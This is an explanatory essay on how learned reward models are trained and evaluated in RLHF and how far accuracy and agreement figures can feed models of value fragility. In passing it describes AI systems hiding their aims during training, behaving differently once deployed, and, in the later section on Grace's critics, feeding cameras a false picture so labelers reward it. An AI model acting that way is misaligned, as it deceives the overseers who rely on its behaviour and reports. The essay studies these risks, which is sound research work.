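# Estimating the size of specification error in learned reward models

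## How reward models learn from comparisons, and four figures used to judge them

A reward model is a program that gives each output of an AI system a score that represents how much people prefer it. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and chooses one. They then use its scores to train a second system, usually a language model (a program that produces text), towards answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes it as a method for problems whose goal is hard to specify. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, let alone define "good" in a formula.

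A learned reward function never exactly matches what the people concerned intend, and the difference is called the specification error. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score in 80% of test comparisons. The remaining 20% doesn't measure the specification error, because it only counts wrong verdicts on one collection of pairs. It doesn't show how much worse the wrongly favoured answers were, or whether the people who labelled the pairs chose well. Researchers need a number for the size of the error to assess arguments about value fragility, the claim that strongly optimising slightly wrong values yields a future of little value by the right ones, but they mostly have figures like the 80%.

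### From a comparison to a trained system

Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form of the procedure in 2017, for Atari games and simulated robots. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes their method as a loop of three steps: collect comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, and train the system on the fitted reward.

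The best-known version for language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors as labelers. The contractors first wrote example answers, from which GPT-3 learned the general form of a helpful reply. The model then produced several answers to each prompt (a request such as "write a short story about a bear"), four to nine according to Lambert, and a labeler ranked them. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so one labeler's ranking for one prompt can supply many of the comparisons in a dataset.

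Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but most projects reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. These labels are relative, so, as Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong and the chosen one only less wrong than the other.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

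P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the function σ turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is about 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scored the chosen answer 1 point lower.

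Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the underlying assumption that the labeler has a utility for each answer and reports it with noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, a bigger gap in scores means a bigger difference in utility. If the noise varies, the gap mainly tracks how consistently people choose. For example, nearly everyone will reject an answer with a glaring spelling mistake, which produces a large gap over something minor, while a subtle error in medical advice may split the labelers and produce a small gap.

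In the last step the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drift. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which expresses how far the trained system's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting one. In the form that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives, the training maximises

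average score − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, with a score gap of 1. At τ = 1 the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At τ = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. If the reward model had the two answers the wrong way round, the same factor now favours the worse one.

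The size of a score gap therefore matters in training. Under the training objective above, doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ, even though it does not change the order of the answers. The size of the gap does not matter when picking the best of several finished answers, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that any reward function that ranks them correctly is enough.

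### What the four figures compare

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons outside the training data on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labeled as preferred. It ignores the size of the difference between the two scores, so a correct comparison counts the same whether the difference is 0.01 or 5.

Two reports of "80%" can still mean different things. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so the test prompts came from customers who were absent from the training set. Most public benchmarks for reward models reuse prompts from existing tests of language models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) instead took most of the prompts in *REWARDBENCH 2* from unreleased queries that people had put to AI systems. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on a test with two answers. A reward model that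 ranks 80% of pairs correctly would score the right answer above all three wrong ones only about 51% of the time if the three comparisons were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the comparisons share the right answer's score, so the figure would normally be somewhat higher.

The meaning of a reward model's accuracy also depends on the source of the labels. For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues accepted a label when two AI models independently agreed on it. For precise instructions ("answer without the letter u"), they used a program to check the text. They chose tests of correctness because preferences are subjective. Other benchmarks use human preference as the standard, so high accuracy on them shows agreement with people's taste more than with fact.

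Inter-annotator agreement involves no reward model at all. It compares annotator with annotator, and measures how often two of them give the same verdict on the same comparison. Raw agreement is simply that percentage. Two people who tossed coins would agree half the time, however, so researchers often report a chance-corrected figure, most commonly Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

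"Chance" here means that each annotator keeps the same overall mix of verdicts but gives them independently of the other. A kappa of 1 is complete agreement and a kappa of 0 is no better than chance. Imagine two annotators who judge 100 comparisons and agree on 76. If each of them picks the first answer half the time, chance alone yields 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52. The same 76 agreements look quite different under other habits:

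| Each annotator's mix of verdicts | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer 50%, second answer 50% | 76% | 50% | 0.52 |
| First answer 80%, second answer 20% | 76% | 68% | 0.25 |
| First answer, second answer and tie, one third each | 76% | 33% | 0.64 |

Neither version shows why annotators disagree. Two annotators may disagree because one was careless or because they want different things from an answer. They may also agree because they share a bias. Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the known biases in preference data, and two annotators who both have it will agree with each other and mislead the reward model.

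Agreement between labelers and experts measures how often a labeler's verdict matches an expert's on the same comparison. The expert is someone who presumably knows better, such as a doctor reading medical answers or one of the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions. Unlike inter-annotator agreement, this figure treats one side as the reference, so a disagreement counts as the labeler's error. But the reference can also be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of judges, with an unattainable oracle at the top that always returns the true verdict. Below it are reference judges, which only approximate the oracle, and then the judges that supply rewards in training. Agreement with a reference judge, including a human specialist, therefore does not establish that a verdict is correct.

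The last figure is the accuracy a reward model loses when its inputs differ from its training data, a change called distribution shift. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish shifts in the subject of the questions, in their difficulty and in the format of the reasoning being scored. A fall in accuracy on pairs from 80% to 70% removes a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing, which shrinks from 30 points to 20. RLHF itself causes some shift, because the language model's answers change during training. Ouyang and colleagues could collect new comparisons on the improved model and fit a new reward model to them, although most of their data came from the earlier stage.

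### Three gaps behind the word "error"

A reward model can predict its labels perfectly and still be wrong, because the labels record what people chose when asked. Those choices may differ from their endorsed preferences, meaning what they would still prefer after adequate information and reflection. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". Lambert adds that it is unclear whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether hours of repetitive labelling shift what they prefer.

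A further difficulty is that pooling many people's choices produces a single score, which depends on who was sampled and how the fitting combines their choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this score is therefore not a neutral "human preference". If 60% of users firmly want short answers and 40% firmly want long ones, the Bradley–Terry fit is a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of short answers, a mild preference that nobody in the population holds. A reward model that has learned this gap perfectly will match 60% of the individual labels.

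Held-out accuracy measures the gap between the reward model and the labels, and the loss on unfamiliar inputs shows how that gap widens. Agreement between labelers and experts is evidence about the gap between the labels and endorsed preferences, but only to the extent that the experts' verdicts resemble considered judgments. Inter-annotator agreement is relevant to both gaps, because inconsistent labels are harder to predict and cannot all express the same preference.

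These gaps do not simply add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labels match endorsed preferences on 85% of pairs and a reward model matches the labels on 80%. When the reward model disagrees with a wrong label, it matches the endorsed preference, because a pair has only two possible verdicts. If it disagrees with every wrong label, it matches endorsed preferences on 95% of pairs. If it agrees with every wrong label, it matches them on 65%. Independent errors would give 71%. Knowing both percentages therefore still leaves a range of 30 points, and none of these figures account for how serious each mistake is.

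A trained system's own aims can also differ from what its reward model favours. Training uses the scores only to adjust the language model, and nothing in the procedure copies the reward function into the system as a goal. Suppose a reward model favours cautious medical advice. A system that cares about patients' safety and a system that is cautious only on prompts resembling those in training could earn identical scores throughout training, then behave differently in use. None of the four figures measures this difference, because they all concern verdicts on answers, not what the trained system has come to pursue. Outsiders have little other evidence. Lambert observes that industrial RLHF is closed, which prevents them from checking whether a model's behaviour matches the specification its annotators received.

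### Reward models beside checkers, judges and rubrics

In 2022 the learned reward model was one of the main tools developers used to shape a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. By 2026, according to Lambert, RLHF was one of several components of this process. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimisation. For mathematics and code, many now compute the reward with a program that compares the result with a known answer or runs tests on the code. Liu and colleagues note that such programs work only on tasks with an accessible right answer. Learned reward models can also score responses to questions without one.

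AI judges now make some of the comparisons that people used to make. A language model reads two answers and chooses which is better, and developers use its choices as labels or directly as a reward. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. An AI judge can therefore score very well on consistency while repeating the same mistake every time. He reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

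Written rubrics extend AI judging to open-ended tasks. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a particular prompt. In the scheme Plesner and colleagues use for medical questions, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. With weights of +5, +3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and commits the fault described in the third earns (5 − 2) / 8, or about 0.38.

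Rubric-based reward modeling still uses comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge on pairwise preference data, with a reward for predicting the preferred answer. A rubric lets anyone read and dispute part of the objective. But a judge may mark every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer if the rubric omits something people care about.

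## What value-fragility models need to know about the size of an error

The best-known statement of value fragility, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), also concerns a missing criterion. It claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another imagined mind seeks the feeling of having helped a friend but never helps anyone.

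Each example removes one whole component of human value. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such loss would be fatal, but not that every one would. He gives no way to measure smaller errors, such as a mind that dislikes repetition 10% less than people do.

### What "slightly wrong" refers to

A more general form of the claim is that when any two value systems differ slightly, a future optimised very hard for one will be worth little by the other. This applies between two people as much as between people and machines.

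Whether value is fragile is a separate question from whether people's values converge on reflection. If two people with similar characters think for a long time and arrive at the same values, neither loses anything by letting the other choose, even if value is extremely fragile. If they arrive at slightly different values but value is robust, they lose very little. Only divergence and fragility together imply that most people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. The relevant error for a reward model is therefore its distance from the preferences people would endorse on reflection, which may be larger or smaller than its distance from the labels.

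The strength of the optimisation matters too. Even weak optimisation for paperclips produces little that people value, but that goal is a large error. A system with a slightly skewed idea of honesty may behave almost exactly like an honest one on ordinary requests, and would differ mainly when it searches through very unusual options.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts uses d for the distance between the human-like goals that developers aim for and the goals that an AI system has after a particular round of training. She argues that some distance must be tolerable, because people's values probably differ somewhat even after reflection. Even without AI, then, anyone should expect a future shaped by values slightly different from their own. The question is whether d is small enough, and she points out that nobody knows how small it needs to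 be. She also objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of value entirely, which reveals little about smaller changes.

Grace suspects that d is small, but she gives it no unit. Her d also covers more than a reward model's specification error, because it concerns the goals of the trained system. She expects d to be larger if, for example, the system hides its aims during training, which a perfect reward model wouldn't rule out.

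One way to make d precise is to treat fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes when a system's values change in a specified way and everything else stays fixed. The answer depends on what "everything else" includes. A flawed objective does more damage in a system that searches for the single highest-scoring action than in a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions. It also does less damage in a society that notices and repairs faults than in one that doesn't. Two people who agree about the error can therefore disagree about fragility, because one imagines an unchecked maximiser and the other imagines many systems under regular correction.

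The opposing approach is to set these dynamics aside and choose a distance measure first. "Slightly" has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure the difference between two value systems, and descriptions that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a neural network's learned representation. Once the measure is chosen, one can ask which errors leave the best outcomes nearly intact and reuse the answer in many scenarios. This seems right but incomplete, because the dynamics still limit which outcomes the system can reach.

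The length of a shift can't predict the loss on its own, because the loss also depends on the shift's direction. Near the best outcome, a shift of size δ in some direction reduces value by about ½λδ², where λ measures how sharply value falls in that direction. A shift of 0.1 reduces value by 0.005 if λ is 1 and by 0.5 if λ is 100. If the system can't move the world in the steep direction, an error there causes no loss.

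### When the error is small everywhere

The simplest distance that yields a guarantee is the largest gap between true value and proxy value on any option. Let U(x) be the true value of option x and V(x) its value under the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Call the truly best option x* and the proxy's favourite y. Then

U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy value than y. Perfect optimisation of the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of at most 0.05 leads to a loss of at most 0.1, and the loss reaches 0.1 only if the proxy underrates the best option by 0.05 and overrates the chosen option by 0.05. Further optimisation can't raise the loss above 2ε, so value is not fragile to errors of this kind.

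The guarantee requires the reward model's scores and the true values to be on a common scale. The scores have no fixed zero point, so one has to shift and stretch them to fit the true values before measuring ε.

It also requires a limit on the error for every option that the system can reach, not just on the average error. Suppose a proxy is right on 99 options out of 100 and rates the last one at 1 when its true value is 0. The average error is only 0.01, but if the proxy rates every other option below 1, the system chooses the worthless one.

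Finally, ε has to be small compared with the value the system could obtain. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns an agent a large reward M but also commits it to a very long spell in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it assigns a reward of M/20. An agent that maximises average proxy reward stays at the stepping stone forever. The proxy's error is never more than a twentieth of the largest reward, but the average reward from pursuing the real goal is even lower than M/20. An error of this size permits a loss of 2 × M/20 per step, which is more than the agent could have obtained by pursuing the goal.

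### Leaving out something people care about

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mathematically models what happens when a proxy omits something people value. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world. More of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy includes only some of these attributes, so an optimiser can always increase the proxy by moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

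One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. True value rises at first, then falls as the system reduces the attributes left out of the proxy.

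How far the total falls depends on how low those attributes can go. The best possible arrangement has 5 of everything, for a total of 20. If nothing can drop below zero, the arrangement that maximises the proxy has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two attributes. Its total is 14.1, so the retained value is 71%. If community well-being could instead sink to −50 without using up resources, the total would be about −36.

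The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns cases like the latter. Its condition is roughly that no attribute can become extremely high or low while total utility stays above a fixed level. Under that condition, optimizing a proxy that omits even one attribute eventually drives utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every continuous proxy that increases with the included attributes, so weighting them more accurately doesn't help, and neither does including 99 attributes out of 100 if the last one has no lower bound.

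The model's error input is a list of omitted attributes and a floor for each, and a percentage of correct verdicts provides neither. Learned reward models may also not omit attributes in this strict sense, since a network trained on many comparisons may give some weight to everything that affected the labels. The philosopher Sven Neth made a related criticism in 2026, arguing that the analysis should also cover proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than human values.

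### Counting the states where two value functions disagree

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who check an AI agent's values before releasing it. Each possible state of the world x has a value f(x) for humans and g(x) for the agent. The developers can't make g identical to f, but they can guarantee that g passes some test of similarity to f. They then let the agent optimise the world for g. Cross and colleagues ask whether an agent that passes the test can still have disastrous values.

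Their definition of an optimiser is broad. It takes a target g, an initial probability for each state and a level of power k, and it returns new probabilities that meet four conditions:

- At k = 0 the probabilities stay as they were.
- The expected value of g never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the chance of a state scoring above any given level short of g's maximum approaches 1.
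- As k grows without limit, the expected value of g approaches its maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent for bounded value functions. One qualifying optimiser weights each state by e^(k·g(x)). The exact solution of RLHF with a KL penalty uses the same weighting, with k = 1/τ. Another qualifying optimiser directly selects a single top-scoring state.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy g catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows. They call it η-catastrophic if that value ends at or below a chosen level η. Both definitions are demanding because the outcome must occur from every starting distribution and under every optimiser.

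In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and values run from 0 to 1. The test lets g differ from f on at most a share β of the states. If humans regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/|X|. The proof constructs g by taking f and raising the value of its worst state to 1. This g differs from f on only one state, but the agent now prefers that state to every other. If β is below 1/|X|, the test allows no disagreement, so g must equal f.

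Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches for two trains:

| Final state | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test with β of 1/4 or more. The human value lost to this error depends on k. Suppose all four states start out equally likely and the agent uses the exponential formula. At k = 1 the expected human value is 0.49, compared with 0.61 for an agent with the right values. At k = 10 the figures are 0.26 and 0.87, and at k = 100 they are almost 0 and 0.90. The theorem applies only in the limit, so a developer who wants to know the loss at a particular level of optimisation needs to know k as well as the error.

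Adding switches makes the test much harder. With 20 two-way switches, there are 1,048,576 states, and the developers would have to be sure that the disagreement rate is below one in a million.

The threshold rises if humans regard some states as perfect. Provided f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g can pass exactly when β is at least (|X_{f=1}| + 1)/|X|, where |X_{f=1}| is the number of perfect states. This is because g guarantees a disaster under every optimiser only if it scores every perfect state lower than f does and a worst state higher. If 200,000 of a million states are perfect, this requires a disagreement rate just above 20%.

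A rate of 20% would still not be safe in such a world. An agent could value all the perfect states correctly but wrongly give one worst state a value of 1. Some optimisers would settle on a perfect state, so this g does not meet the definition of a catastrophe. But an optimiser that jumps to a single top-scoring state could choose that worst state.

The disagreement rate, β, also doesn't measure the size of each disagreement, so it can rank a harmless proxy as worse than a harmful one. A proxy that is off by 0.001 on every state has a β of 100%, yet it can lose at most 0.002. Another proxy may lose everything by being wrong about one state in a million, which gives it a β of only 0.0001%.

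### Continuous worlds and a tolerance for small errors

The continuous version by Cross and colleagues allows small disagreements between the two value functions. A state is now a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous, and each equals 0 at some state and 1 at another. The developers draw states from a testing distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the space, and g passes if the probability that the two functions differ by more than α is less than β.

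No choice of α and β rules out catastrophe, whatever f is. Cross and colleagues build the bad proxy by adding a narrow spike to f that rises to 1 at a point where the human value is 0. They add a matching spike down to 0 elsewhere and trim the extremes of f by less than the tolerance. Because the testing distribution is smooth, they can make the spikes so narrow that a random test hits them with probability below β. A strong enough optimiser still finds the upward spike, because the proxy is highest there.

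In a world with many dimensions, the spike can be wide along each dimension and still fill only a tiny fraction of the space. A cube with sides half as long as the whole space fills half of a one-dimensional world but less than a millionth of a 20-dimensional one. Deliberately testing the worst point helps only a little. If humans have a unique worst state and the developers test exactly that state, they rule out total catastrophe, but they don't rule out proxies that bring human value arbitrarily close to its minimum.

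The construction relies on value functions being able to change arbitrarily steeply. Suppose instead that neither f nor g can change by more than K per unit of distance. In a total catastrophe, the gap between them is 1 at the agent's favourite state, and it can shrink by at most 2K per unit of distance, so it exceeds α everywhere within a distance of (1 − α)/2K. With K = 5, α = 0.1 and uniform testing in one dimension, this region covers at least 9% of the space, so a test with β = 5% would exclude every totally catastrophic proxy. In ten dimensions, the same reasoning may need a β below one in ten trillion. A limit on steepness therefore restores a threshold, but someone would have to measure that limit, and the threshold shrinks very quickly as the world becomes more complex.

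### Wrong weights on the right attributes

In their last model, Cross and colleagues return to attributes. The agent now values every attribute that humans value, and its only error is in how it trades them off. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it might cook as many meals as possible from the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

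Suppose, with the formulas they use, that human value is 2a + b and the agent's is a + 2b, where a and b are amounts of two goods. The loss then depends on which combinations are possible:

- If a and b must add up to no more than 1, the agent chooses b = 1 and a = 0. Human value is 1, compared with a best possible 2, so the retained value is 50%.
- If the squares of a and b must add up to no more than 1, the agent chooses a mixture. Human value is about 1.79, compared with a best possible 2.24, so the retained value is 80%.

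The weights are equally wrong in both cases. Only the shape of the set of possibilities differs, and testing the agent's values alone would not reveal that difference.

The general result uses the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the set of possible outcomes is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when humans value some point on the frontier at η or less. The result therefore also limits how much value a wrong weighting can lose. In the example with squares, the lowest human value on the frontier is 1, so even the worst weighting retains about 45% of the best achievable value. Total catastrophe requires an outcome that is neither better nor worse on all attributes than any other, with ties allowed. Cross and colleagues consider regions with such an outcome possible but not very natural.

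The theorems of Cross and colleagues all establish whether a bad proxy exists. As they acknowledge, the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. They add that the spiked proxy isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a prior, which specifies how likely training is to produce each possible value function. A preference for simpler functions is an obvious candidate, but simplicity depends on the abstract computer used to define it, and they can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as they like by choosing a different computer.

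Not knowing which states the errors affect seriously limits what β can contribute to a risk estimate. If errors fall at random among a million states, a single error will probably miss the few states that matter. The same β is far more dangerous if training tends to produce errors on the states that score highest.

### Value as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many of the futures humanity might reach would be nearly as good as the best one, assuming humanity survives and nobody makes a serious coordinated effort to bring the best one about. Their approach to fragility involves no proxy or optimiser. They value extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

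In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of N independent factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the product is 2^(−N), or about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future in this example, scores 0.48. On a scale where this best future is worth 1, the average future is worth about 0.065.

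To apply the model to a particular error, one would need the number of factors and a score for each, because the average score doesn't determine the product. Five factors at 0.82 give a product of 0.37, while four factors at 1 and one at 0.1 have the same average but a product of 0.1. Setting any factor to zero destroys all value, as in Yudkowsky's boredom example. But a 10% shortfall in one factor reduces value by only 10%, which is consistent with Grace's objection about smaller changes. Small shortfalls in many factors can still remove most of the value, since twenty factors at 0.9 give a product of 0.12.

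The assumption that factors vary independently and uniformly is hard to apply to a trained system. Optimizing a reward model that partly tracks happiness and autonomy would presumably raise both, and it might lower a factor the model tracks poorly. The product formula could still describe the value of the result, but the random draws would no longer describe how the factors reached their levels.

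Moorhouse and MacAskill also show that the tolerable error can differ by many orders of magnitude between moral views. On some views, value has an upper limit, and a happy civilisation around one star already gets halfway there. One such view adds up goods and bads separately, applies the same limit to each, and then combines the results. On this view, if a civilisation spreads to every star it can reach and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, the bads amount to a whole star system's worth, and the future is no longer mostly great. Another view subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit, and it could still count a future as mostly great if a significant fraction of it were bad. They find this second view implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance of goods and bads could move a future from worthless to nearly ideal. Testing a reward model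 cannot settle which view is right.

### The inputs compared

These models have no common unit, and developers do not report most of the inputs the models need. Cross and colleagues describe RLHF as a way to partially encode human values in an AI system, but they leave β as a free parameter. Grace gives no number for d.

| Model | Error input | Unit | Set of cases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
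| Yudkowsky | A missing component of value | Present or absent | All components of human value | Almost no value, for some components |
| Grace | Distance d between intended and acquired goals | None given | One round of training | Safe if d is small enough; threshold unknown |
| Limit on every option | Largest gap ε | Value on a common scale | Every option the system can reach | Loss of at most 2ε |
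| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* | Reward wrongly given to a stepping stone | Reward per step | States the agent can occupy | Agent never pursues the real goal |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Omitted attributes and their floors | A list, with a minimum level for each | All attributes people care about | Utility below any chosen level, if the floors are low enough |
| Cross and colleagues, finite world | Disagreement rate β | Share of states | All states, equally weighted | Whether a catastrophic proxy can pass |
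| Cross and colleagues, continuous world | Tolerance α and rate β | Value; probability | States drawn from a testing distribution | A catastrophic proxy can always pass |
| Cross and colleagues, attributes | Wrong trade-offs between attributes | Relative weights | All feasible combinations | Worst case is the lowest human value on the Pareto frontier |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | Number of factors and the score on each | 0 to 1 per factor | All factors that matter to a future's worth | Product of the scores |

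## Four views on whether the measured figures can supply it

There are four main views on whether measured figures such as held-out accuracy and agreement rates can stand in for the inputs that the fragility models need. The arguments for each view are about the values of AI systems in general, so applying them to a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly takes an extra step.

### The error is small and shrinks with data

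Grace argues from the kind of mistake that training produces. She compares a person who writes down human values from memory and forgets boredom, as in Yudkowsky's example, to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. An image generator trained on many photographs rarely makes that kind of mistake. She reports that almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look anatomically odd, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. If an AI system learns her values as well as such systems learn faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

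Grace expects the remaining error to shrink as training data grows, because part of it comes from fitting a function to a limited number of examples. People may also learn their values largely from examples. If so, the differences between people come from a similar process, and developers could probably make training more accurate than human upbringing. She also asks critics to describe a value system that is close enough to a human one to remain after a lot of training but would still be disastrous. She doubts that a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, would qualify.

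The target is also a range of values, since reflection probably won't remove all differences between people. Grace adds that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Incentives can make people with a still wider range of values behave acceptably. Most cruel people, for example, behave tolerably most of the time because it is in their interest, though Grace expects this wider range to be smaller for very capable AI systems. She concedes that a future shaped by someone else's values might still be a huge loss by one's own, but considers that a more general problem than AI.

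Grace's discussion of values doesn't mention any of the four figures, but her argument suggests a use for two of them. Held-out accuracy would show the error shrinking as data is added, and inter-annotator agreement would show how much human judgments vary. Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, and a reward model agrees with each of them on 75%. The model would then disagree with each annotator about as often as they disagree with each other.

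That comparison covers the number of disagreements but not their content. People may disagree mainly on close calls, while the reward model makes some of its mistakes on answers that no informed person would choose. Grace's critics focus on these mistakes. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply to her point by point and argue that current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe.

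The most relevant objection is that an error can be tiny on nearly every case and enormous on a few. For example, if people judge a system's work from camera footage and the system learns to feed the cameras a false picture, labelers will prefer the false picture, and the reward model will learn that preference. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, because the labels are wrong. Differences between people are also a poor guide to this error, because two people with different ideas of justice would both object to the faked footage if they knew about it.

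The analogy with faces has a related weakness. An image generator produces images typical of its training data, but a reward model assigns scores that another system tries to raise. The image that gets the highest possible score from a face-recognition network may not look like a face. So the generator's success is much better evidence for Grace's claim about ordinary cases than for a claim about the highest-scoring ones.

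### Average error says little about the highest-scoring cases

This problem is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Among familiar options, a slightly wrong value function and the true one may be closely correlated. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger set of options, where the correlation breaks down. A top score there gives no information about true value, so one should expect the top-scoring option to be worth only as much as a random option from that set. Such an option would be a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to people.

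An invented example shows why held-out accuracy would miss this. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible answers are very strange. The reward model ranks 90% of ordinary pairs correctly, but its scores for strange answers are unrelated to their quality and vary much more widely than its scores for ordinary answers. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs contain a strange answer, so even if the model ranks those pairs no better than chance, its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.92%. Yet the highest-scoring of the million answers will almost certainly be a strange one, selected without regard to its quality.

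Agreement between people can hide the same problem. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about preventing suffering. They would probably agree on most everyday comparisons. But Carlsmith writes that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to discussing a measured rate. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they warn against inferring that an AI system which acts nicely 95% of the time is "95 percent nice", because a system might act nicely that often for many reasons, most of which don't lead to a good future once it has far more options. They also distinguish between having some human values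 and having all of them at a low weight. A system with all of them might eventually give people a small share of the universe's resources, but a system with only some might preserve humans and edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might still remove its parasites.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to come as close as Yudkowsky's boredom example, in which a superintelligence has every human value except a taste for novelty. They think engineers who could get that close could almost surely also stop the system from acting before they had finished. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes in his 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motivations must be, Yudkowsky says that their book puts little weight on the old fragility thesis because current methods are too crude to come that close. He expects a system to get some terms roughly right in training, while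 the outcome that maximises them elsewhere is far from what its developers hoped. On this view, a precise error rate on ordinary cases doesn't measure how far that outcome is from the intended one.

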